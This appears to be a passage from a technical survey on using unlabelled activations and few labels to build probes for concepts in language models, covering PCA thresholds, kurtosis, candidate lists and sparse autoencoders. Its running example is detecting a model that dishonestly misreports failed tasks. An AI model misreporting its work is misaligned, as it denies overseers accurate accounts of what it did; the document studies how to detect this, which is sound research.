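They offer no theorem, but they re-analysed published benchmarks. One compared ordinary classifiers with self-training, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled examples and then trains on them. Self-training didn't significantly reduce errors on the three datasets where the inputs produced the label, but it helped on several where the label produced some of the inputs or shared a cause with them. In separate regression tasks, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets of this second kind ($p = 0.0156$, the lowest value possible with seven datasets in that test) and made no significant difference on nine where the inputs produced the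 label.

This evidence is modest because Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the datasets by their own judgement and some of the groups are tiny. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that similar results hold for language data. Even so, we can use the condition only to judge when a pool might help.

Schölkopf and colleagues did not discuss which case activations belong to, so the answer here is an argument rather than a finding. Because a network computes its activations from a text, the answer depends on how the concept is related to that text.

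A writer chooses a language before writing the text, and the text comes before the activation. The condition therefore holds, because the concept produces the data. It fails for the letter code from the imaginary table because someone computes that code from the text, so no number of unlabelled questions would reveal the rule.

Concepts about the model's own state are harder to classify. If an early layer represents the situation as a test and later layers use this, the later activations are effects of that state, which is the favourable case. But the label usually comes from a person who applies a rule to the model's output, perhaps by comparing a report with a log. The activations helped to produce that output, so the unlabelled pool can help only to the extent that the labels match the model's state. Dishonesty could be defined by such a rule, for example that the log contradicts the report.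 It could also be defined as an intention to deceive, which, if the model has one, helps to produce the report. The second definition gives the pool its best chance of helping, but people find it the hardest to label.

Many concepts fall between the two cases because the text influences both the activation and the label. Schölkopf and colleagues group such shared causes with the favourable case, so the condition seldom rules out a concept completely.

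A researcher can also make the condition hold by tossing a coin for each prompt and telling the model to lie on heads. The coin toss then affects both the text and the activations, but any clusters may reflect the instruction rather than the dishonesty.

### Labels that only name the parts

Suppose the pool really is a mixture of two distributions, one for positives and one for negatives, and that a researcher knows both but not which is which. The labels then have only one job, which is to name the parts. Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, and a follow-up in 1996, studied this situation. Sinha and Belkin (2007), in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, give the result as follows. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled examples, and many more of the latter, the error above that of the best possible classifier is

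$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) + e^{-cn + o(n)}, \qquad c = -\ln\!\Big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\int\!\sqrt{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}\,dx\Big).$$

Here $p$ is the share of positives, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two densities, and $o(n)$ stands for terms that grow more slowly than $n$. The first part of the error comes from not knowing $p$ exactly, and the pool reduces it. The second comes from mistaking which distribution is positive and which is negative, and it falls exponentially with the number of labels. The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions.

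For two equally large Gaussian groups four standard deviations apart, the integral is $e^{-2}$ and $c$ is 2. With one label, the groups get the wrong names 2.3% of the time. This falls to 0.23% with two labels and about 0.03% with three. Choosing the sign of a Contrast-Consistent Search probe is the same problem, except that the groups are less accurate.

Naming the parts takes more labels when there are more of them. *The Sample Complexity of Semi-Supervised Learning with Nonparametric Mixture Models* gives a bound of order $K \log K$ labels for $K$ classes. Such a number comes from counting the random draws needed to get at least one example from every part. On average, this takes 29 draws for ten equally large parts and about 520 for a hundred.

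The exponential fall also depends on assuming the right mixture. Sinha and Belkin showed that if the true distributions differ slightly from the assumed ones, the excess error falls exponentially only until it is about as large as the misfit. After that it falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a larger pool of unlabelled activations doesn't restore the faster rate. We have no good reason to think that activations follow an exact Gaussian mixture, so the error may fall quickly with the first handful of labels and then more slowly from some unknown level.

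In practice the researcher has to estimate the mixture as well. Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively*, studied a method with two steps. It finds the direction between two equally large Gaussian groups by PCA on the pool, and then uses the labels to choose the sign. Let $r$ be half the distance between the groups, in units of the noise's standard deviation. For $r$ up to 1, and with a large enough pool, the smallest error any method can guarantee in estimating the groups' means is, apart from constants and logarithms,

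$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n + r^2 N}}.$$

An unlabelled activation is worth about $r^2$ of a labelled one. If the groups are one standard deviation apart, four unlabelled activations are worth about one labelled activation. If they are more than two standard deviations apart, the error falls at the same rate with labelled or unlabelled activations.

Țifrea and colleagues also proved that no method has a better rate than both the two-step method and a method that uses labels alone. They call the two-step method wasteful because it doesn't use the labels to find the direction, but ten labels would reveal little about a direction in 4,096 dimensions anyway. In their experiments, self-training could beat both methods, but by a constant factor, which does not change the rate.

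### When a pool can resolve the clusters

Gaussian groups are a strong assumption. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, assumed only that the pool consists of clusters with sharp edges and that the label varies smoothly within each. Their result depends on how the gap between clusters compares with the spacing between examples. In a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, $n$ examples are roughly $n^{-1/d}$ apart.

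Unlabelled examples help when the gap between clusters is narrower than the spacing between labelled examples but wider than the spacing between unlabelled ones. If the gap is wider than that range, the labelled examples are enough to reveal the clusters, and if it is narrower, it can't be detected. In two dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, ten labelled examples are about 0.32 apart and 10,000 unlabelled ones about 0.01 apart, so a gap of 0.1 would be visible only in the unlabelled examples. Unlabelled examples can also help when clusters overlap by a wide enough margin, because the density jumps at the edges of the overlap.

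This doesn't contradict Ben-David and colleagues, who allowed the labels to ignore the clusters. Singh and colleagues assumed that the labels follow them.

Their result suggests that searching directly for gaps in activation space is unlikely to work. In 4,096 dimensions the spacing is 0.9994 for ten examples and 0.997 for a million, so any realistic pool of unlabelled activations is spaced about as widely as the labelled examples. Singh and colleagues note that to get Castelli and Cover's exponential improvement this way, the pool would have to grow exponentially with the number of labels. A search of activations therefore needs a more specific assumption, such as that the concept lies along a single direction.

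### How large a pool PCA needs

Under that assumption one can calculate when PCA will find the concept. Let each activation be

$$x = \mu + y\,D\,v + s\,g,$$

where $v$ is a direction of length 1, $y$ is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and $g$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. A positive is shifted by a distance $D$ along $v$. The variance is $s^2$ in every direction at right angles to $v$, and along $v$ it is

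$$s^2 + p(1-p)D^2.$$

With $D = 4s$, the concept adds $4s^2$ if half the pool is positive, but only $0.158s^2$ if 1% is.

PCA doesn't have the true variances, only those in a sample, and in many dimensions some direction always has a high sample variance by luck. For pure noise the highest is about $s^2(1+\sqrt{d/N})^2$. With 256 activations in 4,096 dimensions this is $25s^2$, although the true variance is $s^2$ in every direction. The concept has to stand out from this noise, and it begins to do so when

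$$\frac{p(1-p)D^2}{s^2} > \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N > \frac{d\,s^4}{\big(p(1-p)D^2\big)^2}.$$

*Sparse PCA* (2024) calls this the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. At or below it, the first principal component is nearly perpendicular to $v$ when $d$ and $N$ are large, so it carries almost no information about the concept. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) applies the same mathematics to mixtures of Gaussian clusters like this one.

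For $p = 0.5$ the threshold is $4{,}096/4^2 = 256$ activations. For $p = 0.01$ it is $4{,}096/0.1584^2$, or about 163,000, of which about 1,630 would be positives. When positives are rare, halving their share roughly quadruples the number of activations PCA needs. Raising the share of positives from 1% to 10% would lower the threshold from about 163,000 to about 2,000.

Above the threshold the component turns towards $v$ gradually. A formula in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at right angles and 1 for a perfect match. With $a = p(1-p)D^2/s^2$ and $\gamma = d/N$,

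$$\cos^2 = \frac{1-\gamma/a^2}{1+\gamma/a}.$$

The table applies it to the example, with the AUROC that the component would have on new activations once labels have fixed its sign.

| Pool size $N$ | Cosine, half positive | AUROC, half positive | Cosine, 1% positive | AUROC, 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.87 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.50 |
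| 300,000 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.995 |

1,024 unlabelled activations are enough for an AUROC of 0.96 when half the pool is positive. Using one random label to choose this component's sign would give the wrong sign 11% of the time, and using ten would do so about once in 18,000 tries.

This assumes that, apart from the concept, nothing in the pool varies more than the noise does. Suppose a nuisance that is independent of the concept, such as page layout, adds variance $b s^2$ along a direction perpendicular to $v$. The nuisance has a threshold of $d/b^2$ and the concept has a threshold of $d/a^2$, so when $b > a$, PCA begins to detect the nuisance with a smaller pool.

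A larger pool doesn't reverse the order. Once a direction with added variance $b s^2$ is above its threshold, its sample variance is about

$$s^2(1+b)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{b}\Big) = s^2\Big(1+\gamma+b+\frac{\gamma}{b}\Big).$$

This increases with $b$ when $b > \sqrt{\gamma}$, which is also the condition for being above the threshold. So whenever PCA can detect both directions, it ranks the one with more true variance higher. With an infinite pool, the sample variances equal the true ones, so the order is the same.

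Even a small nuisance can rank above a rare concept in PCA. A layout difference that splits the pool in half and shifts activations by $s$ adds $0.25s^2$ of variance, while a concept that shifts them by $4s$ but is present in only 1% of the pool adds $0.158s^2$. Real activations also have more noise in some directions than in others, so a rare concept could rank below hundreds of stronger directions. PCA would still find it if the pool were large enough, but far down the list.

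### Rare concepts and the shape of the scores

Besides adding variance, a rare concept changes the shape of the distribution along its direction, giving it a long tail on one side. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. To calculate it, one rescales the scores to mean 0 and variance 1, averages their fourth powers, and subtracts 3. The result is 0 for a Gaussian of any variance, so a nuisance with Gaussian scores gets no credit for being large. In the model above, the excess kurtosis along $v$ is

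$$\frac{D^4\,p(1-p)\,\big(1-6p(1-p)\big)}{\big(s^2+p(1-p)D^2\big)^2}.$$

With $D = 4s$ and 1% positives, this comes to $+1.78$. For the layout difference that ranked first by variance, it is $-0.08$, so a search for the highest kurtosis would rank the concept higher. A score four noise units from the centre adds 16 to the sum of squares used for variance but 256 to the sum of fourth powers used for kurtosis, so a few distant positives affect kurtosis much more than variance.

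Kurtosis also can't reveal a concept when about 21% of the pool is positive, because the expression is zero at $p(1-p) = 1/6$. For more balanced concepts the expression is negative, down to $-1.28$ at $p = 1/2$, so the search should minimize kurtosis instead.

Searching all directions for a concept requires a larger pool of activations than checking one known direction. With 2,000 activations, the sampling error of the kurtosis of pure noise is about $\sqrt{24/2000} = 0.11$, so a value of 1.78 along a known direction would be obvious. But in a search, a single activation can give a direction high kurtosis by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, noise alone gives an activation a length of about $\sqrt{4096}\,s = 64s$. Along the direction that passes through it, its own score is therefore 64 noise units, while nearly all the others are within three or four. That one activation adds about $64^4/N$ to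 the kurtosis, which at $N = 163{,}000$ is 103, far more than the concept's 1.78.

The false value drops below 1.78 only when $N$ exceeds about 9.4 million. This is nearly 60 times the threshold for variance, because the number of activations needed grows with $d^2$ for kurtosis and with $d$ for variance. A single activation has less effect on statistics that give less weight to extreme scores, but these statistics also give less weight to the rare positives.

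Combining the two searches takes fewer activations than looking for high kurtosis alone. A researcher could use PCA to reduce the activations to 100 dimensions, then look for high kurtosis only there. By the same calculation, the kurtosis search would need about 5,600 activations in 100 dimensions, instead of 9.4 million in 4,096. But PCA has to keep the concept among its first 100 components, which still requires a pool well above 163,000 activations and fewer than 100 nuisances with more variance than the concept.

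Other rare features also produce high kurtosis. If 1% of the texts contained computer code, and this shifted activations by $8s$ along some direction, the excess kurtosis along that direction would be about 14. The code direction would rank above the concept direction by either statistic, and without labels we couldn't tell that it was the wrong one.

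## Identifying candidate features and choosing among them with labels

A search of the unlabelled pool can return a long list of candidate features instead of a single direction. The researcher then uses labels only to choose among the candidates, which can take far fewer labels than fitting a direction in 4,096 dimensions. The wanted concept's rank on the list doesn't matter, but the method fails if the concept is not on the list.

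### Counting the labels

Suppose the list has $M$ candidates, each of which marks every activation as "present" or "absent", and exactly one of them matches the concept. The labelled examples are random, half of them are positive, and no label is wrong. The researcher discards every candidate that disagrees with a label. The right candidate always survives. A wrong candidate that agrees with a random label with probability $q$ survives $n$ labels with probability $q^n$, so the chance that any wrong candidate survives is at most $Mq^n$. To keep this below a risk $\delta$, the researcher needs

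$$n \ge \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{\ln(1/q)}.$$

A candidate unrelated to the concept agrees with half of the labels on average. With 16,384 such candidates, the risk that at least one agrees with every label is about 6% for 18 labels and about 3% ($2^{14}/2^{19}$) for 19. Wrong candidates that are related to the concept agree more often, so it takes more labels to eliminate them. The table gives the number of labels needed to keep the risk at or below 5%.

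| How often wrong candidates agree with a label | Labels needed, 16,384 candidates | Labels needed, 1,048,576 candidates | Wrong candidates left after ten labels, out of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 25 | about 16 |
| 75% | 45 | 59 | about 920 |
| 90% | 121 | 161 | about 5,700 |
| 99% | 1,264 | 1,678 | about 14,800 |

The number of labels needed depends little on the length of the list. In the first row, a list 64 times as long requires only six more labels. How closely the wrong candidates resemble the right one matters more. If models mostly misreport work that went wrong, a candidate that detects failed tasks will agree with most labels for dishonesty. A researcher who suspects this can label runs in which the task failed and the model admitted it. One such label eliminates the failed-task candidate, whereas it might take dozens of labels if the runs were chosen at random.

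If the candidates are rarely active, a positive example rules out many more wrong candidates than a negative one does. Suppose each wrong candidate is active on a random 1% of inputs. The chance that it is active on three given positives is one in a million, so three positives are enough to choose from a list of 16,384. Negatives hardly help, because such a candidate is correctly inactive on 99% of them. But wrong candidates that reflect the positives' subject matter are not active at random. If all three positives are reports about email, a feature for email is active on all of them, and ruling it out takes a negative that is also about email, such as an honest report.

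Label errors further increase the number of labels needed. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, even the right candidate will disagree with some of them, so the researcher has to keep the candidate with the most agreements. With each label, the right candidate's lead over an unrelated one grows by one agreement with probability 0.45 and shrinks by one with probability 0.05. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that the unrelated candidate ties or wins after $n$ labels is at most $0.8^n$. With 16,384 candidates, 57 labels are then enough, compared with 19 when the labels have no errors.

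All of this assumes that one candidate matches the concept. If none does, the researcher can't tell from ten labels, because about 16 unrelated candidates will fit them all by chance. With 19 labels, an unrelated candidate is unlikely to fit, so if every candidate fails, the researcher learns that the list contains no match. Related candidates can still fit, however. One that agrees with 90% of labels has a 14% chance of fitting all 19, and if the list contains twenty of these and they err independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one will fit. The researcher would then have a probe that fits every labelled example but detects a related concept, such as failed tasks.

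### Why unlabelled data alone can't guarantee the list

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that, without further assumptions, the candidates found by a search without labels aren't guaranteed to include the concept. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables corresponds to one of the factors that produced the data, such as the size or colour of an object in a picture.

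The simplest example has two factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Any process that produces activations from $z_1$ and $z_2$ has a counterpart that produces the same activations from $u_1$ and $u_2$, so we can't tell which pair is real, even from an infinite pool. If $z_1$ is the wanted concept and a search returns $u_1$ and $u_2$, both candidates mix the concept with something else.

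The same trick works for independent factors with other smooth distributions if we stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate as above, and then reverse the stretching. A search can avoid this problem by assuming that activations are a linear mixture of the factors, which rules out such stretching. If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, independent component analysis can then recover them up to order and scale. The search for high kurtosis is one way to do this. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists kinds of extra data that make the factors recoverable under other assumptions, including paired examples, data from several environments, and time series.

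A year after the impossibility proof, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues published a more encouraging result in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2020). They trained more than 52,000 models and found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset were enough to select good models from those trained without labels. This is consistent with the theorem, since unlabelled data can't guarantee that a training run will separate the factors, but some runs come close anyway and a few labels can identify them. The candidates here are whole models instead of directions. The datasets were images with a handful of known factors, which is a much easier case than the activations of a language model.

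### Filtered datasets and aligned variables

Two later results give sufficient conditions for identifying a concept. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, assume that a hidden vector $z$ produces each input through a function $f$, which can be any differentiable function that never maps two hidden vectors to the same input. A concept is a vector $a$ in the hidden space, and its value for an input is $a \cdot z$. The researcher has a base dataset, such as photographs of all sorts of objects, and several filtered ones, such as photographs of dark red objects. Each filter keeps inputs for which a measurement of one or more concepts, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, equals a fixed value $b$.

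To identify $n$ concepts, $n+2$ datasets are typically enough, provided that the filters are varied enough to tell the concepts apart. The number doesn't depend on the size of the hidden space. For five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space, seven datasets are enough, whereas recovering the entire hidden vector would take about 1,000. The researcher can recover each concept's value up to scale and a constant shift without knowing in advance which concepts each filter involved.

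These are seven datasets, not seven labelled examples, and the case of a single concept shows where the labels have gone. A filter at value $b$ changes the log density of $z$ by

$$-\frac{(b-a\cdot z)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

Take two filtered datasets, one at $b_1$ and one at $b_2$, and subtract. The squared terms cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{(b_1-b_2)\,(a\cdot z)}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

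This is the log-odds that an input came from the first dataset rather than the second, assuming the two are equally large. A classifier that learns to distinguish the two datasets therefore learns the concept's value, whatever $f$ is. But this is ordinary training on labelled data, with the filters as labels. For dishonesty, someone would have to collect one large set of mostly dishonest reports and another of mostly honest ones. If one report in fifty is dishonest, they would have to check about 50,000 reports to find 1,000 dishonest ones. The theorem is useful when inputs can be filtered with little effort, even if the filter is noisy.

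Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with two to four concepts in hidden spaces of three to eight dimensions. The average correlation between recovered and true values was between 0.86 and 0.98. They also applied it to truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but there they assumed that the model already represents truth linearly.

In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) count the labelled examples needed to match learned variables to concepts. They assume that an earlier step without labels has already recovered all the concepts as variables, but in an unknown order, and that each variable may have its own unknown scale or distortion. They use labels to find which variable matches each concept and how to convert one into the other. For each concept, the method predicts the labels from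 all the variables, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of most variables to zero. The variable with the largest remaining coefficients is the best match, and a final step ensures that no two concepts get the same variable.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the method finds the right matches for $d$ variables if the number of labelled examples is at least

$$\frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\Big(p+\sqrt{8p\ln(d/\delta)}+8\ln(d/\delta)\Big)}{E^2}.$$

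Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the labels, $p$ is the number of coefficients per variable, $E$ is half the size of the true coefficients, and $c$ is a constant that grows with the correlations between variables. As in the count above, the number of labelled examples needed depends on the length of the list only through its logarithm. If the variables are uncorrelated and have one coefficient each, the noise is a tenth as large as that coefficient, and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 128 labelled examples for ten variables and 289 for 16,384.

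Small samples usually don't meet the theorem's condition that the correlation between any two variables in the labelled examples be below 1/14, or about 0.07. In a sample of 100, even unrelated variables typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what ten labels can do. Fokkema and colleagues took variables from three published methods and measured the share that their linear version matched to the wrong concept.

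| Method that produced the variables | Data | 10 labelled examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE | Synthetic time series | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iVAE | Synthetic time series | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% |
| CITRIS-VAE | Rendered images | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| iVAE | Rendered images | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows have the same data and matching procedure, yet ten labelled examples were nearly enough in one and a hundred were too few in the other. The difference comes from how well the step without labels separated the concepts. These labels also contained an unusual amount of information. Each labelled time-series example gave numerical values for all ten concepts, so ten examples supplied a hundred numbers, whereas marking ten reports as honest or dishonest supplies ten bits.

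### Sparse autoencoders

For language models, the usual way to produce a list of candidates is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns without labels to rebuild each activation from a few directions. The list of directions, called the dictionary, is typically several times longer than the activation. A common version first computes one number per direction and keeps only the $k$ largest:

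$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b.$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $z$ contains the amount of each direction in the activation $x$. Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and $b$ to make the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. A direction is an active feature when its entry in $z$ isn't zero. In the experiments described next, each activation has 768 numbers and is rebuilt from 40 active features out of 4,096.

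Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, because a dataset may involve thousands of concepts while any single text involves only a few. To find out what a feature represents, they give another language model some texts on which the feature is strongly active and some on which it isn't, and ask what the first group has in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as the Byzantine Empire, two-digit numbers between 10 and 20, and the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia.

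Adding the assumption that features are sparse might get around the impossibility theorem. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that it does in an extreme case. If almost no activation contains more than one true feature, and no two features' directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true features are an optimal solution for an SAE with a large enough dictionary. In 768 dimensions, at most 1,536 directions can meet the second condition, which is fewer than the usual dictionary contains.

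### Whether two runs find the same features

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study a weaker requirement. They call an SAE identifiable if two training runs on the same data give nearly the same dictionary and the same active features, apart from order and sign. Matching results don't show that the features are the true ones, but if the results differ, at least one run has failed to find the true features, supposing there are any.

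Even if every run produces the same dictionary, the features that count as active can differ between runs. Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The activation $(2,0)$ equals twice the first direction, but it also equals $\sqrt2$ times the second plus $\sqrt2$ times the third. If an SAE may use up to two features at a time, it can represent the activation either way, so whether the first feature counts as active depends on the run. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries have this problem for any encoder.

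They also give conditions under which two runs must nearly agree. The SAE must reconstruct activations accurately. Features that occur together must have nearly perpendicular directions, which rules out the example above. The data must contain enough different combinations of features. For instance, no two features can always occur together.

On synthetic data with random directions, a version designed to meet these conditions had nearly the same active features in two runs. The number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either was 0.997, compared with 0.113 for the standard version.

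On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the standard version had an overlap of 0.398, meaning that roughly 23 of the 40 active features were the same in both runs. Letting features take negative values raised the overlap to 0.631, or about 31 of 40. Also penalizing similar features that occur together lowered it to 0.526. The version that did so well on synthetic data had an overlap of only 0.375. Its reconstruction error was 0.148, compared with 0.001 on the synthetic data, so it was far from the case the theorem covers. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem lies in the training process.

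Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested whether SAEs recover known features. They built 768-dimensional synthetic activations from a known dictionary, with an average of 60 features active at a time. With 3,072 true features, the directions learned by a standard SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. This fell to 0.81 with 6,144 features and 0.18 with 12,288. Recovery also got worse when some features were much rarer than others, which is a problem for a rare concept like dishonesty. Their own method, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation instead of using a fixed encoder, recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried.

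Across these settings, dictionaries that agreed more between runs also matched the true features more closely, with a correlation of 0.90. When the true features are unknown, agreement between runs is therefore some evidence that a dictionary has recovered them, at least if real activations resemble the synthetic ones.

A researcher can also partly remedy instability with few extra labels by training ten SAEs and putting all their features on one list. By the earlier count, choosing from a list ten times as long takes 22 labels instead of 19, provided that the wrong candidates are unrelated to the concept. Features that appear in several runs don't invalidate this count, because the bound doesn't require candidates to be independent.

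### Concepts that split over several features

Mueller and colleagues tested whether SAEs isolate concepts known in advance. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They compared SAEs with linear probes on two open language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they used the SAE feature that correlated best with it.

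The probes did substantially better, except when two of the concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier's accuracy generally levelled off at about ten features. An SAE trained on the differences between paired inputs was the best of the SAEs or close to it. This fits the earlier finding that much of the performance of Contrast-Consistent Search comes from its contrast pairs.

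When a concept is spread over ten features, choosing them with few labels is much harder. Suppose the researcher knows that the concept is present whenever at least one of the ten is active, but not which ten they are. There are about $2^{118}$ ways to choose ten features from 16,384. If each wrong set agrees with half the labels, the formula above gives 123 labels. Sets that contain nine of the right features will agree with far more than half, so ruling them out takes more labels, and choosing from a list loses most of its advantage.

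### A test on 113 datasets

The most thorough test of SAEs with few labels is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They expected SAEs to help when labels are scarce or unreliable, or when one class is rare, because a list of meaningful features should make the right answer easier to find. They collected 113 yes-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They got most of their results on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

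Kantamneni and colleagues ran each text through the model and took the activation at the last token. They converted it into feature activations using an SAE that other researchers had already trained on general text, with a dictionary of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features. They then used the labels both to select the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples and to train a logistic regression on those features.

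There were five baselines, all of which used the original activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression after principal component analysis
- nearest neighbours, which classifies an example by the labelled examples closest to it
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

SAE probes might be worse than the baselines on average but still very useful on some tasks, which a comparison of averages could hide. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured how much adding SAE probes to the baselines would help. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation examples and recorded its AUROC on separate test examples, once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added.

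With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The harder conditions were as follows.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average gain from SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 | All baselines, with and without SAE probes | None at any size |
| Imbalance | 19 shares of positives from 5% to 95% | All baselines, with and without SAE probes | None at any share |
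| Wrong labels | 11 error rates from 0% to 50% | One SAE probe against logistic regression | None at any rate |

The third comparison is different because choosing the best method with wrong validation labels is unreliable. In the first two conditions, the selection picked SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks, so they had a fair chance. Across eight tasks with altered test examples, such as translated text, they also often generalised worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

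An earlier study by Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this. SAE probes did best on only 2.2% of tasks when they used the last token, but on 19.6% when they used all tokens and the baselines still used one. When the baselines could also use all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no significant improvement over time. These SAEs all predate the more stable versions of 2026, which nobody has tested in the same way. On a smaller set of benchmarks for Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues' new versions predicted known concepts no better than the standard one.

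If the list lacks the concept, a feature for something else can still score well. The best feature that Kantamneni and colleagues examined for identifying headlines published during the Obama administration seemed to detect strings of numbers, yet it had an AUROC of 0.78. Another feature distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, although it was mostly active on punctuation. The dataset was flawed because its ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop. Logistic regression on the original activations had learned the same shortcut, so having many labels doesn't protect against it if they all come from the same flawed source.

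A more favourable result came from a feature for ungrammatical text, which conflicted with many labels in a standard grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their vote differed from 25% of the original labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the feature matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 features, which in turn matched it far more often than logistic regression. A single feature can't be adjusted to fit errors in the labels. But over all the sentences the three methods were about equally accurate, and logistic regression could also have revealed the bad labels.

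Kantamneni and colleagues describe their result as one data point about SAEs, not a verdict on the whole approach. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help only a little. But their tests show that, with the SAEs of the time, a person with few labels had no reason to expect that using one would give a better probe on average.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues reply that the negative results all come from tests in which the concept was already known. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts. One project used SAEs to find what makes people click on headlines, and another used them to find which concepts a language model represents while it adds two numbers. A probe can't do this, because training one requires labels, and nobody can label a concept they haven't identified.

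The distinction fits the evidence well, though Peng and colleagues acknowledge some positive results for known concepts. They explain the negative results by noting that an SAE only approximates the original activation, so its features can't contain more information about a concept. That explains why SAEs do worse than the original activation when labels are plentiful, but it is less convincing when labels are few. With ten labels, the original activation contains more than enough information, but too many directions fit the labels. Discarding information can then help, provided that the concept survives. It seems more likely that SAEs fail here because the concept is missing from their features or split across many of them.

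Even when researchers have decided to look for a particular concept, such as dishonesty, their labels may match something else they haven't thought of, such as failed tasks. An SAE can help here even if it isn't used as the final probe. The descriptions of the features that best separate the positives from the negatives give a list of things the labels might match. If one of them is "ends with a full stop", the researcher knows which examples to collect next. Logistic regression can also reveal some of these shortcuts, as it did with ChatGPT's punctuation, but someone then has to work out what its highest-scoring texts have in common.

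### Starting from the concepts

The alternative to choosing from a list is to name the concepts first. An early example is CME, which Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues introduced in *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020). It used a small set of examples labelled for several concepts, together with a larger unlabelled set, to train a predictor for each concept on the hidden layers of an image classifier. Different concepts could use different layers. CME then fitted a simple model, such as a decision tree, that predicted the classifier's output from the concepts, to see how the classifier might be using them. The tests used drawings of simple shapes and photographs of birds. CME didn't depend on having a complete list of candidate features, but it needed labels for every concept it was to extract.

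El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) do something similar with SAEs in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They reserve a block of ten numbers for each concept before training starts. The block is zero for every example that lacks the concept and has the same learned values for every example that contains it. Training adjusts these values and the decoder together to reconstruct the activations. Each block therefore belongs to a named concept, but it may also capture other things.

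They tried this on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, using the vectors it converts prompts into. They wrote about 1,500 prompts that combined attributes such as hair colour, posture and location, so each prompt's attributes served as its labels. Replacing the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair changed the hair colour correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including images with combinations of attributes that hadn't occurred in training. It sometimes also changed other parts of the image.

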